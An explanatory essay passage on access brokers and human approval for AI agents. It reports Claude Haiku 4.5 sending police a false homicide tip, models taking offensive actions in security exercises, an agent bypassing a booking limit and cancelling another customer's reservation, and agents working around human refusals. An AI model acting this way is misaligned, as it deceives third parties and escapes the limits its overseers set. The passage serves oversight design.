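According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. One incident shows why a list of bans isn't enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the description, though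 the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A rule that allowed only reading would have prohibited the submission even if nobody had anticipated it.

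The tip also shows that an agent can be doing its assigned job and still give a false account to someone else. Submitting the form was an example task, so Claude could have truthfully explained it to Anthropic, but it invented what it told the police. A service that relies on an agent's stated reason could be misled in the same way, even if the agent is honest with its own user.

Anthropic had reported more serious incidents in September, in which models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic wrote that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given" and never tried to hide the evidence. Checking only whether the models were pursuing the assigned exercise would have found nothing wrong. The records of their actions were more useful. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports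 that most of the October cases emerged from a transcript review that began in July.

Rijo also notes that Anthropic didn't disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so the report can't show how common the behavior is. In a small test by the security firm Aikido, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 got around a simulated gym's limit on booking times in nine of ten runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. In two runs, it also cancelled another simulated customer's reservation, which it could do because the booking system didn't check who was allowed to cancel. The test covered one model and one vulnerable system, so the rate may not apply elsewhere. But a working permission check would have refused the cancellation, however good the agent's reason.

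### Using a reason to narrow access

A broker can still make good use of a reason if a lie gains the agent nothing. One safe use is to choose among permissions that company policy already allows:

access granted = access the policy allows ∩ access the stated task needs

Suppose the policy lets the invoice agent reconcile invoices and prepare audits. The broker could keep a fixed set of permissions for each.

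| Stated task | Ledger access |
|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Read one quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500 |
| Audit | Read the whole ledger and post nothing |

An honest agent gets only the access its current task needs, which leaves less access for a later injected instruction to misuse. A dishonest agent can pick whichever set it wants, but it gets nothing the policy would have withheld. It could also ask for one set and then the other, so the broker should treat two purposes under one task as a reason for review. As future work, McGuinness suggests a similar table, a registry that maps standard task types to permission templates.

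An agent could also request a narrow scope directly, as in Hartman's draft, where its stated reason doesn't affect the software's decision. The table's advantage is that the company decides in advance what reconciliation requires, so the company doesn't depend on the agent to ask for the right scope.

Using a stated reason to decide access works only if the reason can do no more than narrow access or add a check. If the word "reconciliation" moved a payroll request from human review to automatic approval, the agent would be deciding how closely its own request was examined. Hartman's ban prevents that, but it also stops the broker from increasing scrutiny when the reason is bad, which is much less risky. The extra scrutiny would sometimes delay honest agents that explain themselves badly.

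A specific reason can also make a later lie easier to detect. "Finance work" is consistent with almost anything. If the agent instead writes that it needs to find out whether the payment for invoice 1182 went to a contractor, an auditor would expect the payroll log to show something like a lookup of one contractor, not 400 salary records. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the agent lied, since it might have searched clumsily, but it would give the auditor a place to start. This check requires the broker to record the reason before releasing the key and the payroll system to log what the agent reads.

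Before releasing the key, the broker can use the same detail to check the ledger for an unexplained payment on invoice 1182, and refuse if there isn't one. This is better than ignoring the reason or judging how convincing it sounds. It would require only a small change to Hartman's rules, because the software would read an invoice number rather than a sentence. A hijacked agent could still cite an invoice with a real discrepancy, so the key should give access only to the contractor payments and not to everyone's salaries.

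Some requests have no record against which to check the stated reason. An agent arranging a trip, for example, may need to explain why a different hotel would suit the traveller. Hardt's approach of letting a person or a model judge the explanation makes sense there. How far a company relies on that judgment should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do, since a leaked payroll is harder to put right than a poor hotel choice.

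### How well people judge requests

All three designs rely on people for some approvals, and people approve many bad requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how the information in an approval prompt affects this. Participants in each group judged 120 unsafe requests and 120 legitimate ones.

| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
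|---|---|---|
| A conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| A chronological log with more information | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, presented by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The difference between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more.

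If these rates held for the 1,085 requests without a ticket in the earlier example, reviewers using a conventional prompt would approve roughly 52 of the 95 bad requests and refuse about 80 good ones. With the consequence display, they would approve about 23 bad requests and refuse about 140 good ones. Five more bad requests would get through either way because they had a matching ticket. The real results could be worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while these reviewers would see only about one bad request in eleven and might pay less attention.

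Setting limits in advance doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that when participants were prompted about an action that went beyond what the agent should have done, they approved it 40.3% of the time in the human-in-the-loop group and 66.8% of the time in the group that had written its own policies. The second figure covers only the actions that those policies sent for approval, so it doesn't prove that writing a policy made people less careful. But among the first 94 participants in the analysis, the overall share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower in the policy group. McGuinness asks people to review a server's list instead of writing their own, which may be easier, but this study doesn't test that.

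Neither experiment's figures show how people's judgement changes over a long series of prompts, which is what approval fatigue means. The best evidence that fatigue causes harm comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was on in 80 cases. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a prompt might show the command that starts a script but not the script's contents.

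The design of current products encourages this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 production systems that pause to ask for approval, and most ask about single commands or calls. Approving a whole plan, like approving a mission, takes fewer decisions but requires the person to foresee more.

Fatigue could also weaken a broker's automatic checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Hartman's broker compares each request with the agent's past access. If it learned from requests that tired reviewers had approved, it could start to treat unnecessary payroll access as normal and approve it automatically. The company should keep careless approvals out of the history the broker learns from, perhaps by rechecking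 a sample of approved requests.

Refusals can fail too. One person in the same study refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Anthropic's report describes similar persistence. A broker could reduce the problem by keeping a record of refusals for the whole task, so the next approver sees what the agent has already tried.

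In *Approve What, Exactly?*, the designs that tie approval to an action's exact effect needed an average of 0.75 prompts per ordinary task, and agents completed all 97 tasks. However, the approvers were simulated, and the fatigue estimates rest on assumptions about how each prompt affects the next decision. Changing those assumptions changed the ranking of the approval policies. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. An independent record, such as a matching ticket, can help select those prompts.
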